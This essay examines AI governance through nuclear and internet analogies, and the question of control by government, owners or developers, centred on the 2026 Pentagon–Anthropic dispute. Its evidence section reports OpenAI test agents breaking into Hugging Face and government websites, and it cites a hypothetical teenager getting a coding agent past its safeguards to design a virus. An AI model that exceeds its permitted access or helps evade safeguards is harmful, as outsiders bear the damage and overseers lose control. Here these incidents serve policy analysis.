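# Governing AI like nuclear energy or the internet, and who should control it

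## The argument from comparable consequences

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the laws, contracts, technical standards and institutions people use to decide who may build AI systems, how others may use them and who can stop them. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and sell. Nobody has governed anything quite like them before, so people look for guidance to older technologies, particularly nuclear technology and the internet.

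The nuclear comparison is common in Washington. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. It also cites an energy secretary who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". AI developers make the comparison too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that he expects AI to remake all of policy as nuclear weapons remade geopolitics, and he uses the industrial revolution as a second precedent.

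Behind such comparisons stands a short argument:

1. Rules for a technology should be as strict as its stakes require.
2. The stakes of AI are comparable to those of nuclear technology or the internet.
3. So AI needs governance of comparable weight.

Few people reject the first premise, the principle of proportionate governance. Most of the dispute is over the second. But the step to the conclusion is also open to objection, because the "or" joins two technologies that were governed very differently. Nuclear technology is heavily regulated, while the internet, which also changed how whole societies work, got light rules. In the United States, for example, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what their users post. Someone who thinks AI matters exactly as much as the internet could therefore ask for very little regulation. The argument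 needs a further premise, that the older technology received the rules its stakes required, and many people deny this about the internet or about nuclear power.

Even if we accept the nuclear comparison, we still have to decide what kind of rules AI needs and who applies them. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, infers that a company with such a technology must accept being subordinate to the elected government. Noah Smith agrees, and in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* he also worries that the public can use AI systems without a licence or monitoring. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of private ownership. Gibbons distrusts the comparison in most respects but thinks it shows the danger of leaving an enormous decision to one person, whether a president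 or a chief executive. These writers all want serious rules, but each has to add a belief about whom to trust before reaching a view on who should hold override authority, the recognised power to have the last word over a technology.

### What "proportionate" means

Expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, is too simple a basis for deciding how strict proportionate rules should be. Suppose technology A has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 million people, while technology B is certain to kill 10,000 people every year. Both have an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year (for A, 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000), so rules based only on expected harm would be equally strict for both.

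Over fifty years, B kills 500,000 people, and everyone can see it happening. A regulator can try a rule, count the deaths the following year and revise the rule. A has a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody in that time (0.999^50 ≈ 0.95). If a new rule halved the risk from A, the record would very probably show no deaths either before or after the change. The regulator would learn nothing from the statistics until an accident killed 10 million people. A therefore calls for rules that work beforehand, such as tests before release and a search for near misses. For B, liability and recalls may control much of the risk.

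Irreversibility supports the same conclusion. Deaths are irreversible in both cases, but a society that suffers B's losses keeps the courts, hospitals and legislatures it needs to change course. An accident on A's scale might wreck those institutions, or release something that nobody can bring back under control.

The nuclear power industry learned from a limited failure, which would not be an acceptable way to learn about nuclear war. In 1979 a fairly minor cooling malfunction led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Investigators traced the accident to badly designed instruments and alarms and to poor emergency training. According to the Live Science opinion article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, and before the end of that year the American industry had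 founded an institute to improve safety at its plants.

A technology's benefits also matter in deciding how strictly to control it. Smith points out that Americans may own guns but not working tanks, yet anyone may own a car, even though a driver can commit mass murder with one, because the economic cost of controlling cars like guns would be too high. On Smith's account, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, are dangerous like tanks and economically useful like cars. A rule that ignored their usefulness would be disproportionate even if he is right about the danger.

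The most serious difficulty is that people disagree about how likely the harms are. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, recounts with dismay that President Trump told a conference "the whole thing is a hoax". Two people who agree completely about proportion can still differ a hundredfold on A's expected toll, which is 10,000 if its yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 but 100 if the risk is 1 in 100,000.

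In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to such figures for a different reason. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and societies choose to do, so AI should not be pictured as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This seems right, and it also applies to the invented example. A's 1-in-1,000 is the risk under one particular set of rules. To decide how strict the rules should be, a regulator has to compare the risks under several sets.

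Some proposals base the strictness of regulation on something easier to observe than a probability. Rhodes wants the builders' burden of proof to grow as their systems show more capacity to act autonomously. In Ackerman's hostile paraphrase, Anthropic wants regulators to block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people at once. Ackerman treats this as permission to harm the first 50. That reading is uncharitable, but any numerical threshold is open to the same complaint, because some harm will always fall below it.

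### Weapons, power stations and networks

"Nuclear" covers two different arrangements. States own nuclear weapons, which have no lawful private market, but companies can own nuclear power stations and sell the electricity if a public authority permits it. Anthropic has drawn on both. In January 2026 Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, a remark central to Thompson's case for state supremacy. But in its safety roadmap, which Dwarkesh Patel quotes in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the company suggests "nuclear energy or financial regulation" as the closer model for the most advanced systems. The weapons comparison leads to export bans and a government monopoly, while the energy comparison leads to private operation under public inspection.

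The internet analogy is imprecise in a similar way. People use the internet to stand for communication networks in general, but the telephone network developed under quite different rules. American telephone companies were common carriers, which had to serve all customers on equal terms, so requiring AI companies to serve everybody would follow the telephone model. The internet connected many separately owned networks, and companies, engineers, civil society and governments shared the decisions about how it would run.

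Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) describes the review as a general framework for the subject. It sorts the analogies by what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has. The section on use includes nuclear weapons, as a "critical strategic asset", and electricity, as a technology that enables others. The nuclear comparison directs a policymaker's attention to arms races and proliferation, and the electricity comparison to productivity and inequality. The internet has no entry of its own, and the nearest are "information technology" and ordinary software.

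Maas worries about careless analogies, which omit an important trait of the technology or supply one that it lacks, and are then written into law. He does not think that one analogy is correct and the others false. Early metaphors for the internet also carried different assumptions about policy. "Information superhighway" implied a nationally funded road under federal regulation, while "cyberspace" suggested a new territory. The American military adopted the second picture, treated the network as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, and created a Cyber Command. But metaphors have limited influence. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, most participants chose law and order whether they read of crime as a "beast" or a "virus", though the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which leaned more towards public-health measures.

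The argument's most serious flaw is that it assumes technologies of similar importance can be controlled in similar ways. Patel accepts that AI is world-historically important but denies that it resembles a bomb, which does only one thing. He thinks it is closer to industrialisation, which also gave the world chemical weapons and aerial bombing. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons, not by letting governments requisition any factory they liked. He would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and forbid governments to build surveillance states with it.

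Patel's analogy also has a weakness. The same AI model can write a company's software and help an attacker break into it, whereas different factories make poison gas and shirts. Banning the harmful use of a model therefore leaves everyone with the capability. Gibbons makes a related point against the weapons analogy, citing two experts who find no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful capability that can be improved. Live Science concedes that inspectors can count nuclear material more easily than algorithms. Even with these differences, AI could be as consequential as the bomb.

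### Five powers that "control" can mean

The question of who controls nuclear power has no single answer, because "control" covers at least five powers that different people can hold at the same time.

*Owning* means holding the property, with its profits and the right to appoint managers. *Using* means putting the technology to a purpose. For example, only the American president may order the launch of the country's nuclear weapons. *Licensing* means granting or withholding legally required permission for an activity. *Stopping* means halting a running system or a project under way. *Compelling* means forcing an unwilling owner to supply the technology or to drop limits on it. At an American nuclear power station, a company can own the reactor and use it to make electricity, while a federal regulator licenses it and can order a shutdown.

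Current proposals for AI use different powers from this list. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the major AI companies through a $7 trillion fund that would pay every person in the United States $1,000 a year. *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, covers both his plan and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from one Democratic and one Republican congressman that would require companies to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. A law for compelling companies, the Defense Production Act of 1950, already exists, and early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use.

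An argument for one power does not carry over to the others. Owning half of a company's shares would give the public votes in its affairs, but would not by itself let the public switch off a model. A regulator who can stop a model has no right to use it for surveillance. Thompson's reasoning looks less secure once we separate these powers. He begins with the power to use, asking who should decide when and how American military capabilities are used, and his answer, the elected president and Congress, is hard to dispute. But he ends with a choice in which either the company gives up the final say over how its models are used, or the government destroys the company or removes its chief. Patel accepts Thompson's starting point. He says that he would probably refuse Anthropic's terms himself if he were defence secretary, since no military can let a supplier keep a kill switch on equipment it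 relies on. But he holds that the government has no right to go further than refusing to buy.

Thompson would reply that this holds only for ordinary suppliers. If AI rivals the American military, then a private company that owns it is a rival power, whatever the terms of its contract. Smith finds this decisive, reasoning that a state cannot function without a monopoly on force. The argument therefore depends on how powerful AI is or will soon be, and Thompson grants that the models of early 2026 were nowhere near rivaling the military.

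### Who paid for it

The American government funded and directed the Manhattan Project, so at the start it owned the bomb, and the question of taking control from a company hardly arose. The government also funded the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet. By contrast, companies built the frontier AI models with private capital, and they hold the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

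Private firms financed, trained and own the frontier models, but governments were paying for AI research decades before the current companies existed. Maas's review mentions the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme of about $1 billion that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of "machines that think". The same agency, then called ARPA, had paid for the ARPANET. One programme does not show how much today's models owe to public research, but it is enough to contradict the claim, which commentators sometimes make, that AI came entirely from the private sector.

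That narrower claim matters in practice because a government that wants any of the five powers over AI has to buy it, legislate for it or seize it, and each route has drawbacks that the builders of the bomb did not face. No private company invented nuclear weapons, so Thompson has to ask his readers to imagine one that did.

It is much less clear that a technology's origin matters to who *should* control it. A bomb from a private workshop would be just as dangerous as one from a government laboratory, so the argument from stakes applies equally to both. Private origin does strengthen the objection from property, which Patel relies on when he notes that the Pentagon could sign a contract with one of Anthropic's competitors instead. He admits that this objection would be much weaker if only one company could build the technology.

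### The evidence of 2026

Until 2026, people defended the second premise mainly with forecasts, but that year they could point to events. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In September, OpenAI confirmed that in the middle of the year its agents had also gained access to websites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American capital markets. The company had not noticed at the time, according to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026). Live Science reports that the agents also accessed a government healthcare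 website in Australia.

Another incident involved an AI error rather than disobedience. Rhodes reports that a chatbot led American analysts to believe that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and that the military drew up plans to seize the ship before someone caught the error.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the decision. In February the company had treated an earlier model as "High", the level below. The new rating is evidence that OpenAI thinks the stakes have risen, and it comes from people who know the model well. But OpenAI is grading its own product on its own scale. It has reasons to exaggerate the danger, since a dangerous model is an impressive one, and reasons to play it down, and outsiders cannot easily tell which are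 stronger.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal makes a serious sceptical case. Its two writers have spent much of their careers on environmental and nuclear risk and claim no expertise in AI. They find little sign that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. The agents repeated tactics that their training had rewarded. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products, set impossible tasks, and confined the agents poorly. The essay argues that every high-profile incident involved models under test, and that none involved a released product with reasonable safeguards. Such tests are meant to find out where models fail, just as engineers push prototype aircraft to extremes to find out where they fail.

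This weakens the claim that the incidents show ordinary users' chatbots are about to run amok, but it does less to weaken the case for rules. Hugging Face and the Department of Commerce had not volunteered to be part of an experiment, and a test flight that comes down on somebody else's property is a matter for the authorities, whatever the pilot was trying to learn. Whether the agents had anything like intentions also matters little to the case for rules, because a company ran software it could not contain and outsiders bore the consequences.

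The incidents cannot establish that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology. On the public record nobody died in the break-ins, and the damage was small beside Chernobyl, let alone Hiroshima. The incidents are evidence that a developer is more likely to lose control of a system, but estimates of the worst outcome still depend on forecasts and on ratings like OpenAI's. The *Breakthrough Journal* writers think the forecasts are wrong to focus on human extinction. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads, though it has enough to kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, and that an AI-enabled nuclear war would be unthinkably bad even if humanity survived. They also accept that governments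 and criminals can do terrible damage with AI as a tool. Even these sceptics therefore grant that the consequences may be catastrophic, but they dispute the claim that the machines themselves will be responsible.

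## The case for final control by elected government

Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States had taken nuclear technology into public ownership and put civilians in charge of it. People who want elected officials to have final control over AI often have this precedent in mind. Their arguments became more pointed during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Some are predictions about what governments will do and others are claims about what governments ought to do, and the two are easy to confuse.

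### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The army had run the Manhattan Project, and after the war a bill drafted in the War Department would have let serving officers hold the top posts in a permanent nuclear agency. Scientists who had worked on the bomb protested. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill to create a full-time civilian commission. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 265 votes to 79, and President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

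The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent and could remove for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He had to transfer the nation's atomic weapons to the Commission, along with the plants, patents and contracts of the wartime project. The armed forces had a liaison committee, which could object to the Commission's decisions on military matters. If the secretary of war or of the navy agreed with an objection, he could take it to the president, whose decision was final.

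Congress extended government control beyond weapons by making all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Commission. This included any material that private laboratories produced in future, for which they would be compensated. Hospitals and universities could hold some with permission, but the Commission could not distribute enough for a bomb. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb, although it could hire private contractors to run them.

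The Act's secrecy rules were just as sweeping. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, except what the Commission decided could safely be published. Information was restricted even if no official had classified it, so the rules covered a bomb design that a physicist worked out alone. Such information later became known as "born secret". Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States risked the death penalty. Congress had toughened this part of the bill after news broke in February 1946 of Soviet spying in Canada. The Act also revoked patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, again with compensation.

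If this regime were copied exactly for AI, the public would own the weights of frontier models, the companies would become contractors, and research papers on training methods would be secret from the first draft. Few people who compare AI to nuclear weapons ask for that much.

The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that Congress did not specify in the Act who could order the use of a weapon. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the military held nearly all the bombs but could not use them without the president's authority. Civilians therefore kept control of the weapons after giving up custody of them. Similarly, the Pentagon could keep an AI model on its own servers while elected officials decided what soldiers could do with it.

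### Luckey's argument from democracy

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, makes an openly moral argument in a post that Stratechery reproduces. He asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. His best point is that contract terms are rarely as simple as they look. If a supplier bans autonomous weapons except for defence, somebody has to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive, and a carrier group off the coast of a hostile country could be called defensive or offensive. A supplier with such a term in its contract gains influence over decisions that belong to government.

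In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey predicts that if every supplier set its own limits, officers would have to check each operation, plan and tool against five companies' different versions. He also recalls that Google withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Angelo's *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (2026) reports his view that a company which chooses its customers by stricter rules than the law requires prefers "corporatocracy" to democracy. Luckey says he would follow the government's instructions on whom to sell to and whom to refuse. His position is consistent, but it is easy for him to hold because his company was founded to modernise the American military.

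Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for public oversight of AI, replies that Luckey confuses two ideas of what it means to believe in democracy: that elected leaders set military policy, and that private citizens must supply whatever those leaders want. For example, a pacifist printer can accept the army's right to fight a war and still decline to print its recruiting posters. Wiblin thinks a state that can force people to work on any project it likes resembles China or North Korea more than a democracy.

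Wiblin also cites a YouGov poll for the *Economist*, in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. A poll does not bind an elected government, and Luckey could answer that voters who want such limits should elect people who will legislate for them. But Luckey also said these decisions should be "in the hands of the people".

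The harder objection is that the law can permit uses of AI that lawmakers never approved. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the models for any lawful purpose, whatever Anthropic preferred. Amodei gave an example of what this might permit. The American government can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. Congress never decided to allow that, but left the purchases alone when nobody could do much with the records.

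Thompson, who firmly sides with the government, concedes much of this. He observes that many supposed protections against surveillance were only the difficulty and expense of carrying it out, which AI removes. He even says one might have hoped that telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's against the surveillance Edward Snowden exposed. But he wants new laws and stronger oversight to solve the problem, because he thinks relying on an unelected executive leads to something more despotic.

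Final control by elected government is the right answer if the legislature acts. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger who also wants elected leaders to set defence policy, complains that Congress was absent from the affair. While it stays absent, "any lawful use" covers everything that officials think of before a law restricts it. The 1946 Act dealt with a similar gap by barring the Commission from licensing a new civilian use of atomic energy until Congress had received a report on its likely social, political and economic effects and had ninety days in session to respond. A comparable rule could delay new kinds of AI surveillance, and it would leave the decision with elected representatives, as Luckey wants.

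### Thompson's argument from power

Thompson thinks Luckey's argument is good but calls his own "much more basic and brutal". He considers international law fake because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. A company with AI as powerful as those weapons would have similar immunity from its own government, so Thompson thinks it must either submit to the government or be destroyed.

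This is plausible as a prediction, since governments do guard their monopoly on force. But Wiblin objects that Thompson slips from what powerful actors will do to what everyone else should accept. A shopkeeper who refuses to pay protection money can expect a broken window, and he may be foolish to refuse, but that doesn't mean he owes the money. Thompson could reply that he is only giving prudent advice. The advice would then depend on how likely the government is to succeed, and working courts limit an official's power to punish a company.

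Readers have disagreed sharply about what Thompson is recommending. Gruber reports that the journalist Nilay Patel called Thompson's column a "full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber himself read it as a case against rule by corporations. The column supports both readings. The argument from power applies equally well to a dictatorship, since Beijing has as much reason as Washington to crush a private rival. Thompson therefore needs a separate reason to prefer an *elected* government, and when he says he wants the decisions to rest with Congress and the president, he is relying on Luckey's argument.

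Wiblin also doubts that fear of a private superpower explains what the Pentagon did. Officials with that fear would have worried about the whole industry, proposed legislation, guarded against leaks to China and tried to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead they punished one company over its contract terms. This is good evidence about the officials' motives, but it does not refute Thompson's general argument, which Wiblin says he partly agrees with.

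Thompson's own views on open models, whose weights anyone can download, raise a more awkward problem. He favours them because he expects many groups to build powerful AI whatever anyone does, and thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI. If he is right, no single company is likely to become a rival to the state. But the government would not have final control either, because it cannot easily withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

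### Smith's two arguments about weapons

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, gives Thompson's argument a better moral foundation. He argues in Noahpinion that citizens should care about the state's monopoly on force because without it the state cannot carry out their will, and their votes achieve nothing. Smith also doesn't think competition between AI companies would help, because if several of them controlled superhuman systems, the world would have a few warlords instead of a single emperor.

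The same fear applies to elected governments. If whoever commands a superhuman AI becomes "Emperor of Earth", as Smith puts it, then giving a president that command makes the president emperor. Elections restrain presidents partly because presidents need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a sufficiently capable AI could replace many of those people. Smith's reasoning supports control by elected government only if power within that government is divided. Congress divided power over nuclear weapons production in 1946. The president could not simply run the Commission himself, but the Commission needed his express consent, obtained at least once a year, to make weapons.

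Smith also argues that customers could use AI agents as weapons. He imagines a teenager, rejected by a classmate, who gets round the safeguards on an AI coding agent and has it design a lethal virus with a long incubation period. The agent then finds a laboratory to make a sample and post it to him. Smith thinks some attack with AI agents is extremely likely, because people eventually put every technology to destructive use. He suspects governments have not regulated agents as weapons because nobody has yet used one that way, much as few people saw airliners as weapons before September 2001.

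This argument combines a forecast with a moral claim, that nobody should distribute weapons to the public without oversight. Even if we accept both, they don't justify subordinating companies to the Pentagon. Eric is dangerous whether his software came from Anthropic's owners or the Treasury. The remedy would be to check users or test software before release, and a regulator could require a private company to do either. Smith himself says that the safeguards companies build into their products are now almost the only protection against someone like Eric.

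Most uses of AI are civilian, and rules designed for weapons would make no sense for them. Even the Pentagon's published list of uses for generative AI, which the Takshashila Institution quotes in the essay discussed below, includes accounting, health records and legal analysis as well as weapons and command. Congress faced the same problem with atomic energy. It admitted in the 1946 Act that it could not foresee the effects of civilian uses, wrote most of the rules around military ones, and rewrote the law in 1954 to let private companies build power stations.

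The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* turns this objection into an argument for government control, saying that as AI enters every part of civil life, the stakes become too high for governments to act only as customers and occasional regulators. A company serves its customers and investors, whereas a democratic state serves and answers to all its people. Taken alone, this argument seems to justify too much government control, since electricity and banking also enter every part of life and most countries leave much of both in private hands.

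Its stronger point is that, unlike an electricity company, an AI company with a small lead could use its code-writing models to build better ones, and the lead might grow until nobody could catch up.

People called for central control of atomic bombs in 1945, and hardly anyone now thinks Congress should have left the bombs to the market. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution eventually brings such calls, always in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. That is a fair warning about the habit, but the atomic bomb example suggests that the calls are sometimes justified.

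### How the nuclear comparison came back on Anthropic

In an interview at Davos with Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, Amodei compared selling chips to China with arming North Korea. At the time, the American government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors in China. Within weeks, Amodei's critics were using the comparison against his own company.

Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* gives the fullest version of the charge. AI companies spent years comparing their products to nuclear weapons and asking for controls on their spread. They expected to be the technology's responsible stewards, and the controls would also have kept out competitors. The government then agreed that AI was too dangerous to leave unchecked but rejected the companies as its stewards.

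Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, imagines that a private corporation has built the atomic bomb in 1945. Its chief executive offers President Truman a version with a switch that disarms it over any population centre, while the company keeps its own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg admits that the right response is not obvious, but says that anyone who objects to government control must explain who deserves the power more. He writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, so he is not disinterested.

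The story is persuasive largely because it includes a private arsenal. Without it, Truman would only be dealing with a difficult supplier. AI developers do keep their models' weights, so the comparison is apt if those weights are comparable to a stock of bombs, but the story shows much less if they aren't yet.

Amodei's original remark asked the state to forbid a sale to a foreign rival, which commits him to less than his critics suppose. Someone can think a government should stop arms exports without thinking it may force a manufacturer to make any weapon it orders. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen nevertheless sees hypocrisy in everyone who wanted government control of AI and then opposed the Pentagon. Wiblin answers that someone can want the fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes.

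The critics are right that a company cannot tell the public its product may rival nuclear weapons and also expect the public to treat its terms of service as an ordinary commercial matter. But the state's claim to final control depends on how dangerous AI is, and Amodei's analogy makes that claim neither stronger nor weaker.

### Nationalisation

Ackerman, writing in October 2026, concludes that the present owners of the AI companies cannot be trusted, a conclusion Amodei would like to avoid. He points to Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and still works there. Ackerman also reports the suspicion that such forecasts are meant to inflate the companies' value before they sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building a machine that could cause human extinction or committing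 fraud, but he thinks either is reason to distrust the owners.

This is an effective reply to a company that asks for trust, but it is a weaker argument for ownership. Inspectors could also find out what is happening inside the company, just as tax authorities uncover fraud in businesses they don't own.

Others have predicted nationalisation. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast that the state would end up with its own AI project. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions that essay but considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports a cruder prediction by Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, that an industry which takes white-collar jobs and also spurns the military will bring nationalisation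 on itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that it might be better if a government project built artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), but that this did not seem very likely on the current path.

An article in Mint objects that the government understood the science of the bomb because it had run the project, whereas an agency that seized an AI company might not know how to run it. The researchers could also resign, and a government that had taken the weights and computers could not force them to keep working.

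The 1946 Act partly answers the concern about expertise. The Commission owned the plants but could pay contractors to operate them, and nine civilian advisers helped it with technical questions. An AI commission could likewise leave the existing staff in place. Making the final decision also takes less expertise than building the technology. Truman did not need to know how to enrich uranium. But officials still need some expertise to draw on. Anthropic refused to supply fully autonomous weapons partly because it judged present models too unreliable, and an official who overrules that judgement needs someone competent to check it. The Pentagon has some people who can do this. Takshashila Institution notes that the Pentagon's Task Force Lima warned of invented answers, security flaws and poor evaluation methods, and urged leaders to use generative AI only where it was well suited.

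### Shares, inspectors and first call

Kalash argues that nationalisation usually starts with shareholdings, subsidies, control over computing power and national security vetoes, rather than with a seizure. He thinks that by this standard it has already begun.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill is the most ambitious of these schemes. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in their own shares. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* describes a seven-member commission that would oversee the resulting fund. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial soundness. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, or $350 billion if it reached the size Sanders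 expects. The payments he promises to every American would leave almost nothing from that sum for health care, education and housing, which it is also meant to support.

Sanders's moral case is that the public should share the proceeds of AI because it draws on generations of books, songs, research and conversation. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) answers that influence does not create ownership, since every inventor works with what earlier people left behind. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the public already owns half of each company, but it does not address the separate argument from danger, which would apply even if the developers had invented everything themselves.

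President Trump prefers voluntary deals modelled on the one with Intel, in which the government took 9.9 per cent of the common stock for $8.9 billion without a board seat. Asked whether he might do the same with OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Altman proposes that six large companies each give the government a 5 per cent stake. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these stakes at about $800 billion in total and think that is far too little.

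A larger stake in a company does not necessarily bring more control. The U.S. government owns about a tenth of Intel but has no director on its board. In U.S. Steel, it has unusual influence over how the company operates through a "golden share", a special share that carries power over certain decisions. Sanders wants the government to have both a financial stake and control, with voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions that harm the public.

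A government that owns shares also has an interest in the share price. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That gives officials a reason to help the company grow, when they may also have to decide whether to delay its next model. American Action Forum fears that a government with stakes in the dominant firms would protect them from newcomers. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies with completed or announced federal stakes. It repeats a question from the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin about who would get a contract if the Pentagon owned part of one supplier and a competitor offered a better price.

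Other partial measures avoid this conflict. Government employees could work inside the companies, with access to safety tests and unreleased models. Similarly, the 1946 Act required contractors who produced fissionable material to submit to frequent inspection. Officials could also have priority access to models or computing power, just as the Commission provided for its own needs when it decided how much material to distribute. But seeing a dangerous test result would not by itself give officials the power to order a halt, and priority access would leave open what the government may do with the models or computing power it receives.

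Kalash suggests that the government take small, non-voting stakes, with the returns going into a separate fund. These would reduce the temptation to meddle in a company's business, though the government would still profit when the company grew. Luckey, Thompson and Smith wanted elected officials to have power over what the company's models do, which non-voting stakes would not give them.

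## The case for limits set by the developer

A company can limit what customers do with its AI models without claiming to run the country's defence. Usage restrictions are the limits a developer sets in its contracts, policies or models. Anthropic put limits into its Pentagon contract and built safeguards into its Claude models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove them, its CEO, Dario Amodei, refused and published his reasons.

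### Amodei's two exceptions

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He says that Anthropic never objected to any particular operation, and that national security agencies already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He refuses two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human taking part.

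PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no* gives Amodei's estimate that Anthropic supports 98 to 99 per cent of potential applications. The estimate counts uses without weighing their importance. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier report in Fortune (2026) that Anthropic also banned "lethal" and "kinetic" military applications. Amodei doesn't mention this ban. If there was one, the Pentagon had a broader complaint than his estimate suggests.

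His objection to surveillance starts with the government buying Americans' personal records without warrants. He adds that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged a privacy problem and that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice. He supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so his objection depends on whom the state watches.

Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values but doesn't explain why. One reason is that voters can replace a government only if its opponents can meet, organise and talk to journalists without officials knowing about every conversation. An official with an up-to-date profile of every citizen could find those opponents early and make their lives difficult, perhaps without breaking any law. Legality would be a poor defence of this, because the people he is watching include those trying to change the law.

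The objection to autonomous weapons is mostly practical. Amodei thinks they may prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are too unreliable and the necessary guardrails do not exist. Even a fairly accurate model might be unfit for the job. Suppose a drone examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are rocket launchers, and classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly. It will probably find all 10 launchers, but it will also mistake about 100 other vehicles for launchers. A fully autonomous drone would attack all 110 or so, whereas a person reviewing them first could rule out most of the mistakes.

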